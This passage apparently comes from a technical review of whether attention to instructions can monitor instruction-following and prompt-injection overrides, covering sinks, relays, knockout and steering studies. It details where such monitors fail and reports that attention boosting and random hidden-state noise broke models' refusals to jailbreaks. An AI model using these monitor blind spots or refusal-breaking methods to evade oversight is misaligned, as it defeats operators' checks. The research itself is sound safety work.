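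The sink's location matters as much to a monitor as its size. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped the start token with the sixteenth token of each text. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89 per cent of heads still had a sink at the first position, which now held an ordinary token, and 43 per cent had one at the start token's new position. Qwen2-7B adds no start token, and 82 per cent of its heads had a sink on whatever token came first. If the system prompt comes first, that token may be its opening marker or its first word. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, by contrast, only 3 per cent of heads had a sink at the first position without the start token.

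Kiya and colleagues attribute the effect to the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is just its own value vector. When they forced the sixteenth position to attend only to itself in Qwen2-7B, the share of heads with a sink there rose from 0 to 51 per cent.

An attention sink inside the system prompt can make the total attention on the instruction misleading. Suppose a head gives the sink 0.80 of its attention and splits the other 0.20 equally between the rest of the instruction and the data. If the sink counts as instruction, the total is 0.90. During an override, the rest of the instruction gets 0.02 and the data gets 0.18, so the total falls only to 0.82, even though the instruction's share of the non-sink attention falls from 50 to 10 per cent. A harmless prompt where the sink gets 0.60 and the remainder is again split equally has a total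 of 0.80, which is lower than the total during the override.

Deleting every sink-like token from the calculation risks discarding useful information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks encode global information that shapes the output. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in image generators that use a language model to read the prompt, chat-format markers are the main sinks and also help carry the prompt's meaning. In a text model, a marker that comes after the instruction can hold a great deal of information about it, but a standard start token holds none because it comes before the instruction.

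Changing a transformer's architecture can also largely remove attention sinks. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments on models with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the average attention weight on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. An alarm threshold set on an ungated model would therefore be meaningless on a gated one.

### Relays

A later token can take in information from the instruction in an early layer and pass it on in a deeper one. Suppose that in layer 5, the marker after a system prompt attends to the instruction with a weight of 0.8. In layer 20, the last token of the prompt attends to the instruction with a weight of 0.05 and to the marker with a weight of 0.5. If we multiply the weights along the path, the indirect route comes to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times the direct one. A monitor that reads only layer 20 would count the direct 0.05 and miss the indirect route.

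Multiplying attention weights along paths is crude because it ignores the value vectors, but it has some theoretical support. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper bound on how strongly one token can affect the final vector at another position, and the bound sums these products over every path through the layers. Direct attention covers only a few of those paths.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, gave an early demonstration with GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Their prompts contained a few example texts, each followed by a label such as "Positive", and then a new text to classify. When, in the first five layers, they stopped the label words from attending to anything before them, the predictions changed markedly. Doing the same in the last five layers made hardly any difference, and neither did blocking random other words. In the deep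 layers, the final position's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer with an AUROC close to 0.8. By then the label words' vectors carried enough information from the examples that Wang and colleagues could replace the examples with those stored vectors and lose little accuracy.

Instruction tokens can pass on information from elsewhere in the prompt. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, a picture and a passage that supported different answers, plus an instruction that said which source to use. The evidence reached the answer mainly through the instruction tokens, and blocking the direct route from the evidence to the answer had a negligible effect. In the decisive layers, the choice of source decoded at the instruction tokens matched the choice at the answer in over 90 per cent of cases,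 whether or not the model had obeyed. So when the model used the wrong source, that choice was usually already present in the instruction tokens. High attention to those tokens would have suggested that the model was following the instruction, even as it passed the wrong choice on to the answer.

This can happen only if the instruction comes after the material it governs. Neither experiment traced a system prompt through a long conversation, so it is unknown how much of the prompt's influence reaches the reply through later tokens.

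More attention to a relay need not mean more influence either. Dangal and Shakya tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation act as relays in small base models. Inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words did. But when they raised the attention that existing function words received by 16 to 24 per cent, GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B showed no overall gain. They conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain. The evidence is limited, since they confirmed the increase in attention only at short distances.

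### Length

Suppose a prompt has 50 instruction tokens, and a head's scaled score is 2 for each of them and 0 for every data token. The exponential of 2 is about 7.39, so the instruction tokens together add 50 × 7.39 = 369.5 to the softmax denominator, and each data token adds 1.

| Data tokens | Instruction attention | Weight per instruction token relative to weight per data token |
|---|---|---|
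| 200 | 0.65 | 7.39 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 7.39 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 7.39 |

The head favours each instruction token by the same factor in every row. To keep instruction attention at 0.65 with ten times as much data, it would have to raise the instruction tokens' scores by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. But the gap between a head's scores has an upper limit, according to a proof cited by Barbero and colleagues, so attention must spread out as the context grows. If the maximum gap were 10, a single favoured token could get 96 per cent of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 18 per cent among 100,000.

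When a long tool output lowers a head's attention to the instruction, the head's output contains proportionally less of the instruction's value vectors, but the model does not necessarily follow the instruction less. A detector that reacts to this drop in attention will therefore raise false alarms on long, harmless documents.

Distance can also make attention and influence diverge. Dangal and Shakya found that average attention to a token 50 places back was 79 to 90 per cent lower than to one 5 places back. They then gave models four facts about invented names and tested whether they ranked the right name above the other three. As the distance to the fact rose from 10 to 80 tokens, LLaMA-3.2-1B's success rate rose from 35.5 to 58.5 per cent and OPT-1.3B's from 36 to 84 per cent, even though attention falls steeply over that range. The spacing between the facts also changed, which may explain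 the rise, but there is no sign that lower average attention made the models worse at recalling the facts.

### Averages over heads

The average attention to instructions over all heads can stay constant while individual heads change a great deal. If instruction attention falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in one head and rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in another, their mean is 0.45 before and after. Large changes in a small group of informative heads can also have little effect on the average. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and if ten of them each lose 0.5 of their instruction attention while the rest stay the same, the overall mean falls by only about 0.005.

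Attention heads in the same model can behave very differently. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, according to *Surgery* (2026), the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink and the first head of layer 1 has a weak one. Mudarisov and colleagues sorted heads by the token that contributes most to their output, counting both weight and value. Heads dominated by the current token made up only 5.8 to 17.2 per cent of each model. In the others, either the sink was central or no source dominated, and the more common of these two types varied by model family. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking about 5 per cent of the heads, chosen for their role in the task, damaged a model's ability to use the source it was told to use.

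Averaging attention over layers is also a problem because the same position can hold different content in each layer. Brunner and colleagues warn against adding up attention to a position as though it always represented its original word. In the label-word experiments, averaging would have combined the stage when the labels gathered information from the examples with the stage when the final position used that information.

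### Consequences for a monitor

To allow for value size, a monitor can compare the vectors that the instruction and the data each add to a head's output:

$$C^{l,h}_t(I)=\Big\|\sum_{i\in I}\alpha^{l,h}_{t,i}\,f^{l,h}(x_i)\Big\|$$

The measure sums the vectors before taking the length, so opposite vectors cancel as they do in the model. In a gated model, the calculation should also include the gate. The model already computes the values, so the measure adds only modest computation if the monitor watches a few heads. It does not solve the problem of non-unique weights. In the four-token example, the instruction adds (0.4, 0.4) with one set of weights and (0.1, 0.1) with the other, but the head's output is the same. An operator therefore has to check any threshold against what the model did.

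It is best to find sinks by experiment, using harmless prompts and testing each model separately, because the first position is only the most likely place. The monitor should exclude sinks from both the instruction's total and the total it is compared with. The weight on the sink is still worth recording, because a head that puts nearly all its attention there is close to inactive, and the way it divides the rest is not very reliable.

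The simplest correction for length is to divide the weight on each part of the prompt by its number of tokens, which gives the constant 7.39 in the table. This overcorrects for heads that pick out single tokens. If a head always gives 0.9 to one instruction token and 0.1 to all the data, ten times as much data makes the corrected ratio ten times as high, although the division of weight has not changed. Comparing each reading with harmless prompts of similar length and format avoids assuming that weight grows in proportion to length, but it requires more calibration data.

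The case against averaging favours a separate reading for every head, combined with learned coefficients like those of Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

Relays are the hardest to allow for. A monitor can track the tokens just after the instruction separately, and it can read attention in several layers and at several positions. *AgentWatcher* does something similar to find the source of an agent's action. It finds the short stretches of context with the most attention, which often contain delimiters, and keeps the text on both sides because the delimiter may have gathered its content from there. Placing the authorised instruction before any untrusted text also keeps injections out of the instruction's tokens, though in a long prompt this puts the instruction far from the reply. But attention weights only show where a head draws from, so no selection of tokens or heads will reveal what a relay's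 vector contains.

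## Does cutting or boosting attention to instructions change what the model does?

Measuring attention cannot by itself show that a model used its instruction, but cutting that attention (attention knockout) or boosting it (attention steering) can test whether it did. Both can change behaviour a great deal, so attention to instructions is a cause of instruction-following in at least some models and tasks. A monitor may still be unable to predict compliance from the smaller differences in attention that occur in normal use.

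### How attention knockout works

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout to trace how models recall facts. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 statements each, using only statements that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The answer depends on the subject, "Beats Music", so the last position must somehow get information from the subject's tokens.

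To find out where this happens, Geva and colleagues set the attention scores between the last position's query and the subject's keys to minus infinity. They did this in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. The subject's attention weights became zero, and the softmax distributed the full weight of 1 among the remaining tokens. The rest of the model ran as usual. They recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell, then moved the window and repeated the test.

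Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent and did the most damage in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") before the subject. These patterns can differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more to factual recall in Qwen models than earlier work on GPT models had suggested.

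Blocking attention to the subject at a single layer is often not enough, because each layer adds to a position's vector without erasing what is already there. If layer 20 is blocked, layer 19 or 21 may still bring in information from the subject. Blocking a wider window of layers prevents more of this but shows less precisely which layers matter.

Knockout also increases attention to the tokens that aren't blocked. In the earlier prompt with the instruction "Summarise this" and the data "Rain fell", one head gave 0.52 of its weight to the start marker, 0.26 to the instruction and 0.14 to the data. Blocking the instruction raises the start marker's weight to 0.71 and the data's to 0.19. If a head originally gave the instruction 0.9, blocking it makes every other weight ten times as large. Some of the change in output may therefore come from the extra attention to other text.

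### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis provides terms for the effects that such experiments measure. It involves a cause, an outcome and a mediator on a path between them. Here the cause could be the presence of an instruction, the mediator the output of a few attention heads, and the outcome the probability that the model complies. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) credits the underlying methods to Pearl (2001) and to Vig and colleagues (2020).

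Write $Y(x,m)$ for the probability of compliance when the prompt is $x$ and the mediator has the value $m$. Let $x=1$ be the prompt with the instruction and $x=0$ the prompt without it, and let $M(x)$ be the value that the mediator takes naturally with prompt $x$. Then

$$\text{total effect}=Y(1,M(1))-Y(0,M(0))$$

$$\text{direct effect}=Y(1,M(0))-Y(0,M(0))$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=Y(0,M(1))-Y(0,M(0))$$

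The indirect effect is what the instruction achieves through the chosen heads alone. The direct effect is what it achieves through every other route.

Suppose a model answers in French 95 per cent of the time when the prompt includes the instruction "Answer in French" and 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't, so the total effect is 0.90. With the instruction in the prompt but the heads' output copied from a run without it, the rate is 85 per cent, so the direct effect is 0.80. With no instruction in the prompt but the heads' output copied from a run that had one, the rate is 35 per cent, so the indirect effect is 0.30. The direct and indirect effects add up to more than the total because the two routes partly duplicate each other. Removing the heads' contribution lowers the rate by only 10 percentage points, although that contribution alone raises it by 30.

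Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another, so the value is one the model really produces with some prompt. Knockout instead sets attention weights to exactly zero, which a softmax over finite scores never produces, and this difference matters for monitoring.

### Knockouts on instruction tokens

Zhang and colleagues instructed vision-language models to rely on either a picture or a passage of text. They ran knockouts on 2,000 examples, blocking three layers at a time, and scored each knockout by how much probability it moved from the answer that obeyed the instruction to the competing answer. This score excludes changes unrelated to the choice of source.

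In the deep layers, blocking the reply's attention to the instruction tokens sharply reduced how often the model used the right source. This could have been because those tokens were close to the reply, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with a nearby instruction about format, "Answer the question with a single word". Blocking the format instruction's attention to the picture or passage had little effect, even after the two instructions swapped places, but blocking it for the instruction about the source substantially worsened performance.

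The route through the instruction also mattered for longer outputs. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption pictures that came with misleading text. When they blocked the instruction tokens' attention to the picture in layers 14 to 16, the captions' METEOR score, which measures how closely they match human captions, fell from 20.0 to 2.3. Blocking the caption's own attention to the picture in the same layers left the score at 20.0.

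They then switched off heads by setting their outputs at the instruction tokens to zero. In examples where the model had originally followed an instruction to use the text, switching off the 40 most important heads lowered compliance by about 60 percentage points. Switching off 40 random heads had very little effect. In examples where the model had not complied, scaling up the outputs of the 30 most important heads corrected up to about 60 per cent of the failures. Scaling changed the heads' outputs but not where they attended, so it does not show that more attention to the instruction would have had the same effect.

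These heads were specialised. Switching off 30 of them only reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on IFEval, a general test of instruction-following, from 66.4 to 65.3 per cent. A monitor built on heads that matter for one type of instruction may therefore be of little use for another.

Zhang and colleagues measured how each layer's attention shifted the balance between the two answers. On average, the shift favoured the instructed source even in the examples where the model used the other one. Attention helped the instruction in these failures, but not enough. A signal can therefore influence compliance without distinguishing success from failure.

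In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied knockout to robot-control models, which receive camera images and a written task and produce movements. One was π0.5, in which image and text positions can attend to each other during prefill. The table gives π0.5's success rates, in per cent, on four sets of simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per set. Each knockout covered all layers.

| Blocked attention | LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | Goal | Spatial | Object |
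|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| From actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| From actions to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Between images and text in prefill | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Between images and text in prefill, and from actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

On the Goal tasks, the robot did just as well when its action positions could not attend to the text. But when images and text could not exchange information during prefill, success fell from 96.0 to 11.5 per cent. The image positions probably picked up the instruction and passed it to the actions. A monitor that tracked how much the actions attend to the instruction would therefore have measured a connection the robot did not need.

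Blocking all text lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of about 14 percentage points over the four sets, but blocking only the words of the task lowered it by 1.3. Most of the loss seems to come from blocking the start marker and the newline that surround the task. The average success rate of the other main model, OpenVLA, fell from 70.5 per cent to zero when its actions could not attend to the prompt. But that prompt places the task inside a fixed template ("What action should the robot take to ...?"), which was blocked too, so the drop does not prove that the robot needed the task itself.

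On LIBERO-10, blocking attention between images and text reduced success to zero, but also blocking attention from the actions to the text raised it to 71.5 per cent. Text positions that received no information from the images may have disrupted the actions. With both blocks in place, the instruction had no obvious route to the actions, yet the robot still completed most of the long tasks, presumably because the scene made the task clear. Success is therefore a poor measure of instruction-following here. When Shi and colleagues changed the target object in the instructions, the robot often carried on with the original task.

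### System prompts and conflicting instructions

Few published experiments block a text model's attention to its system prompt. Most experiments on conflicts between instructions instead change the hidden state, the whole vector at a position, which combines what attention has gathered with everything else the model has computed. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) and *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) both patch hidden states. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) patches activations from a run without a system prompt into a run with one. This comes closer to measuring the effect of the prompt itself, but the paper tests only 10 coding queries per model.

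Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive of these experiments in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, testing five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A system prompt made each model a customer service agent for a fictional company, and many of the 300 user queries were attacks that tried to override that role. When a model obeyed an attack, they replaced its hidden state at the last prompt token with the average from runs in which it had resisted. They did this at one layer at a time and counted how often the model then resisted.

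In Qwen3-4B, patches before layer 19 of 36 had little effect. At layer 24, replacing the whole hidden state turned 90.5 per cent of the overrides into refusals. Replacing only that layer's attention output did so in 21.4 per cent of cases, as did replacing only its feed-forward output. At the six other layers tested this way, replacing the attention output alone did so in 1.2 to 10.7 per cent of cases. Wen and colleagues concluded that layer 24 does not compute the decision and that the relevant information builds up over earlier layers. Attention across many layers could still have contributed much of that information. But on this evidence, a monitor that reads attention at the last prompt token in one layer would miss most of what controls the outcome.

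The results were weaker outside this setting. On two public collections of more varied attacks, intervening at the best layer reversed only about 12 per cent of overrides. The outcome also depended much less on a single token in reasoning models, agents and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined conflicts without an attacker, such as when the system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of conflicts. On a subset of four conflicts, adding a suitable vector to its hidden states at layer 12 raised the rate from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. Steering with the vector that best separated the two outcomes in the model's activations reached only 15.6 per cent. So the internal signal that best predicts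 the outcome can be a weak means of controlling it, and an effective means of control may be a poor predictor. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that steering vectors built from social cues strengthened instruction-following whether the instruction came from the system or the user, so they would not help against an injected instruction.

Experiments on heads that attend strongly to the system prompt are also rare. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) switched off such heads in a vision-language model, which barely changed or even improved its scores on tests of whether it describes pictures accurately. The paper suggests that these heads are redundant. But those tests hardly depend on the system prompt, and if the prompt contained the model's attention sink, many of the heads may have been nearly inactive already.

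### Raising attention to the instruction

Knockout can show that a model needs an attention route, while steering increases attention along that route to test whether the model does better. PASTA (2024) was an early general steering method. According to *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), PASTA selects a set of heads and multiplies the terms for everything outside the instruction by a small number, such as 0.01, before the softmax normalises the weights. A later method, SpotLight, works on all heads and raises the instruction's weight wherever it is below a target.

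Guardieiro and colleagues propose a simpler method, InstABoost. It adds a constant $B$ to the scores of all instruction tokens in every head and layer, which multiplies their terms in the softmax by $M=e^B$. A head with instruction attention $A$ then has

$$A'=\frac{MA}{MA+(1-A)}$$

The table applies the three rules to heads with different starting values, using a factor of 0.01 for PASTA, a target of 0.3 for SpotLight and $M=5$ for InstABoost.

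| Original instruction attention | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

PASTA removes almost all attention to the rest of the prompt in the heads it selects. SpotLight mostly changes heads that had given little attention to the instruction, while InstABoost preserves more of the differences between heads.

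Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They chose the strength of SpotLight and InstABoost using separate validation examples. The scores below are average success rates, from 0 to 1.

| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
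| Jailbreak | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Toxicity | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

InstABoost clearly helped with emotions and jailbreaks, and probably with personas. It made no difference to question answering, and the small drop on toxicity was well within the margin of error. PASTA and SpotLight sometimes did worse than the instruction alone. More attention to an instruction can improve compliance, but how much depends on the task and how the method distributes the extra attention.

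In the jailbreak test, success means getting the model to answer requests that it normally refuses. InstABoost scored 0.594 and the plain instruction scored zero, but random changes to the hidden states scored 0.825. Many kinds of disturbance can apparently break a refusal, so InstABoost's gain is weak evidence about attention in particular. The result also shows that boosting strengthens whichever instruction the user of the method selects, including a harmful one.

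Too much attention to the instruction can make the model ignore the rest of the prompt. Guardieiro and colleagues told the model to sound sad and asked how it defined art. With SpotLight's attention target at 0.2, the reply was sad and about art, but at 0.4 it expressed sadness and ignored the question.

### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues explain these effects with a model of instruction-following as logical inference. The prompt supplies rules of the form "if these facts hold, add that fact". Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the context, and at each step attention selects the rules whose conditions are met. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply, the boosted instruction rules together get a share of approximately

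$$\frac{me^B}{me^B+k}$$

To override the instruction, a competing rule has to push harder than before, and the required push grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{me^B+k}{m+k}$$

With $e^B=5$, the factor is (10 + 8)/10 = 1.8 for two instruction rules and eight competing ones, and (40 + 2)/10 = 4.2 for eight instruction rules and two competing ones. The formula also explains why heavy boosting does damage, since the competing rules include the user's question and everything else the model needs for a relevant answer.

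The theory assumes that all applicable rules start with equal attention scores, that inapplicable rules score much lower, and that the boost is smaller than this gap. It also assumes that all rules contribute to the output on the same scale, although value vectors in real models differ greatly in length. Boosting works only if the model already treats an instruction as applicable, because a boosted rule whose conditions are not met still gets almost no weight. The rules also belong to a simple fragment of logic, which does not easily fit an instruction such as "be tactful".

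Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small model trained on logic puzzles, using suffixes designed to make it forget a fact or suppress a rule. With a larger $B$, a suffix needed more repetitions to cause these failures, while accuracy on clean puzzles fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 per cent. This supports the theory in a setting that resembles its assumptions. It also means that boosting makes an override harder but not impossible, because an attacker can add more repetitions.

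### When extra attention does not help

Dangal and Shakya used a very similar intervention on function words and punctuation. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every head and layer of three small base models, and the extra attention brought no overall gain.

In one of the three, OPT-1.3B, the measure of how well context carries over distance improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short range and worsened by up to 1.53 at longer range. A fourth model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, got worse by up to 5.03 points. So even a real increase in attention to a token does not always help.

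However, these results are weak evidence against InstABoost. None of the models was trained to follow instructions, the largest had only 3.2 billion parameters, and the boosted words were not instructions. The two LLaMA models had only two random seeds each, so the harm to the larger one may not replicate. The increase in attention was also small. In OPT-1.3B, average attention to a function word five tokens back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, whereas InstABoost with $M=20$, the strongest setting in its search range, would raise a head's attention to instructions from 0.02 to 0.29.

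The two studies are compatible if extra attention helps only when the attended vector contains useful information that the model would otherwise underuse. The vectors for an instruction to sound sad meet this condition, but the vector for a comma often doesn't.

### Why a cause can be a poor predictor

Attention to instructions can be necessary for compliance without predicting when a model will fail to comply. Suppose a model can follow its instruction only if instruction attention stays above 0.05, and on ordinary prompts it is between 0.2 and 0.6. Knocking out that attention would then prevent compliance every time. But failures on ordinary prompts would have other causes, and instruction attention would predict them no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

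*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes something similar in jailbreaks, where an attacker wraps a harmful request in text meant to bypass the model's refusal. Switching off carefully chosen attention heads substantially reduced how often the model complied. Scaling the outputs of important heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, or biasing their attention, had weak and inconsistent effects. The wrappers also drew the model's attention, but by about the same amount whether or not it complied. Results from removing a head completely were a poor guide to the effect of changing it slightly, which is the kind of change a monitor has to work with.

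Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two routes carry the same instruction, blocking either one alone may have no effect, even though the model uses both. In π0.5, blocking the actions' attention to text in a few layers at a time made almost no difference on LIBERO-10, but blocking it in all layers reduced success from 93.5 to 39.0 per cent. An experimenter who tested only a few layers at a time would have concluded that this attention did not matter. Similarly, if a monitor detects low attention on one route, this may be harmless because another route still carries the instruction.

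Self-repair makes the size of an effect harder to interpret. When an experimenter removes a component, later components sometimes change their output and make up part of the loss. Suppose one head adds 3 points to a model's score for complying and a later head adds 1. If the later head adds 3 once the first is removed, the total falls only from 4 to 3, and the first head appears to be worth 1 point instead of 3. Self-repair differs from redundancy because the later head doesn't add the extra 2 points in a normal run. A knockout with little effect is therefore poor evidence that a head contributed nothing. A sudden drop in one head's attention could trigger similar compensation in normal use.

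An intervention can also put the model into an internal state that no real prompt produces. The recovery of π0.5 after a second block is probably an example. Wen and colleagues found another in Qwen3-4B, using prompts that the model sometimes resisted and sometimes obeyed. Replacing the hidden state with random noise of the same size cut the rate of resistance from 57 to 15 per cent, a bigger change than any of their meaningful patches produced. Automatic checkers can also count broken outputs as compliance. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering runs, a checker judged that the model followed the system prompt in 27.6 per cent of cases, although 98.3 per cent of all outputs were repetitive loops. Reading the outputs and comparing the results with those from random heads or random vectors help to expose such artefacts.

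The amount of attention can also mislead. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports that the positions where the reply begins accounted for only 6 to 8 per cent of all attention to the true topic of a request, but carried most of the causal effect in R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers altered this model's internal state so that it took the request to be about something else, attention from the start of the reply to the true topic rose to between 2.0 and 3.4 times its normal level, but the model remained mistaken. Attention may rise because of a conflict, in which case high readings would accompany failure even if attention itself helps the model get things right.

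A more direct test would use prompts that a model follows on some runs but not others. An experimenter would copy only the attention weights on the instruction from a failed run into a successful one, and vice versa. If compliance switched, the natural differences in attention would be responsible. Wen and colleagues ran a similar test with hidden states. On prompts with mixed outcomes, patching in a hidden state from a comparable run that had resisted raised the rate of resistance from 57 to 87 per cent. None of the studies described here has swapped attention weights on an authorised instruction in this way.

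## Does attention predict whether ordinary instructions are followed?

Models break many instructions without an attacker being involved. For example, a model may exceed a word limit, drift out of its assigned role in a long conversation, or reason at length and then leave out something the user asked for. Knockout and steering can change how often a model complies, but an operator who only watches attention can detect these failures only if the readings differ between responses that comply and responses that don't.

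### Conditions, models and single responses

Some studies compare conditions, such as short and long conversations, and others compare models, such as one model before and after extra training. A monitor has to compare single responses from one model in one setting, and a link between attention and compliance across conditions or models may not help it do that.

Suppose a model handles 100 short conversations and 100 long ones. In the short ones, instruction attention is always near 0.3 and the model complies 90 times. In the long ones, it is always near 0.1 and the model complies 60 times. Within each group, attention is unrelated to which responses fail. Over all 200 responses, low attention still predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.70, because most failures come from long conversations. Message count would give the same AUROC. Attention's AUROC is 0.5 among the long conversations, where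 an operator most needs a warning.

### Reasoning that crowds out the request

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions better if they write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests used 541 IFEval prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, and 1,150 ComplexBench instructions, each combining several constraints. With reasoning, 13 of the 14 models did worse on IFEval, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. The table gives the percentage of constraints that four of the models satisfied.

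| Model | IFEval, direct answer | IFEval, with reasoning | ComplexBench, direct answer | ComplexBench, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 35.9 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |

To look for a cause, they measured attention in the two smallest models in the table. GPT-4o picked out the words in each prompt that state a constraint, such as "no commas", and the researchers matched those words to tokens. Each model then ran twice on the same prompt, once answering directly and once reasoning first. In both runs, they measured attention only while the model wrote its answer. With $C$ for the set of constraint tokens, $\mathcal{A}$ for the positions in the answer and $H$ for the number of heads in a layer, the constraint attention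 of layer $l$ is

$$\beta^{l}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{l,h}_{t,i}$$

This is the average weight on one constraint token, whereas instruction attention is a sum over tokens. The attention drop is $\Delta\beta=\beta_{\text{direct}}-\beta_{\text{reasoning}}$.

Constraint attention dropped for most prompts. On average, the drop was larger when reasoning made the model satisfy fewer constraints than when it helped, especially in the early and middle layers. Li, Yu and colleagues also inspected hundreds of individual traces and found that, when reasoning helped, constraint attention often rose as the answer began. They concluded that lower constraint attention predicts the failures that reasoning causes.

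The positive drop by itself is weak evidence. Reasoning adds text between the prompt and the answer, and the extra length alone would usually lower the weight on each constraint token. The reasoning may also repeat the constraint, and the answer can draw on that repetition, but constraint attention counts only the original words in the prompt. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) scored passages of reasoning from five sizes of Qwen3 for relevance to the constraint, and the most relevant passage was mostly in the first third of the reasoning.

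The larger drop in the failed cases is better evidence, although the failure itself could cause part of that drop. An answer that exceeds a word limit is longer, so its later tokens spread their attention over more text. Reasoning length is a less likely explanation, since Li, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between it and instruction-following.

How well the drop separates individual successes from failures depends on how much the two groups overlap. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With 100 cases in each group, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the AUROC is only 0.58. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations.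 Comparing the averages for successes and failures therefore doesn't establish that a monitor would work. A live monitor also has only one run per prompt, so computing $\Delta\beta$ would require the model to answer every prompt twice.

In the same study, the researchers also trained a classifier for each model to predict, without using attention, whether reasoning would help with a given instruction. Validation accuracy was typically 75 to 92 per cent, and using the classifier to decide when Llama-3-8B-Instruct should reason raised the model's IFEval score from 59.0 to 69.7 per cent. An attention monitor should have to beat this kind of baseline.

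### Drift over long conversations

Instruction drift is a model's tendency to follow its system prompt less as a conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured it by having two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts talk to each other. One copy might be told to reply only in French. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program scored how likely the reply was to be in French. Across 200 of these conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to adopt its partner's.

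They then added up the attention that one head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt in 12 conversations. This total stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the total would have declined smoothly as the conversation grew. They suggest that the pattern arises because the model's own text stays close in direction to the system prompt's vectors, while the other speaker's text introduces new directions.

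This was a small demonstration, and the drift and attention figures came from different models. Li, Liu and colleagues called the result "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention. Both change as the conversation gets longer, so the comparison is between rounds. It doesn't show whether eighth-round conversations with less attention to the system prompt comply less than other eighth-round conversations. They also found that raising attention to the system prompt made LLaMA2-chat-70B more stable, which supports a causal role for attention but doesn't answer that question.

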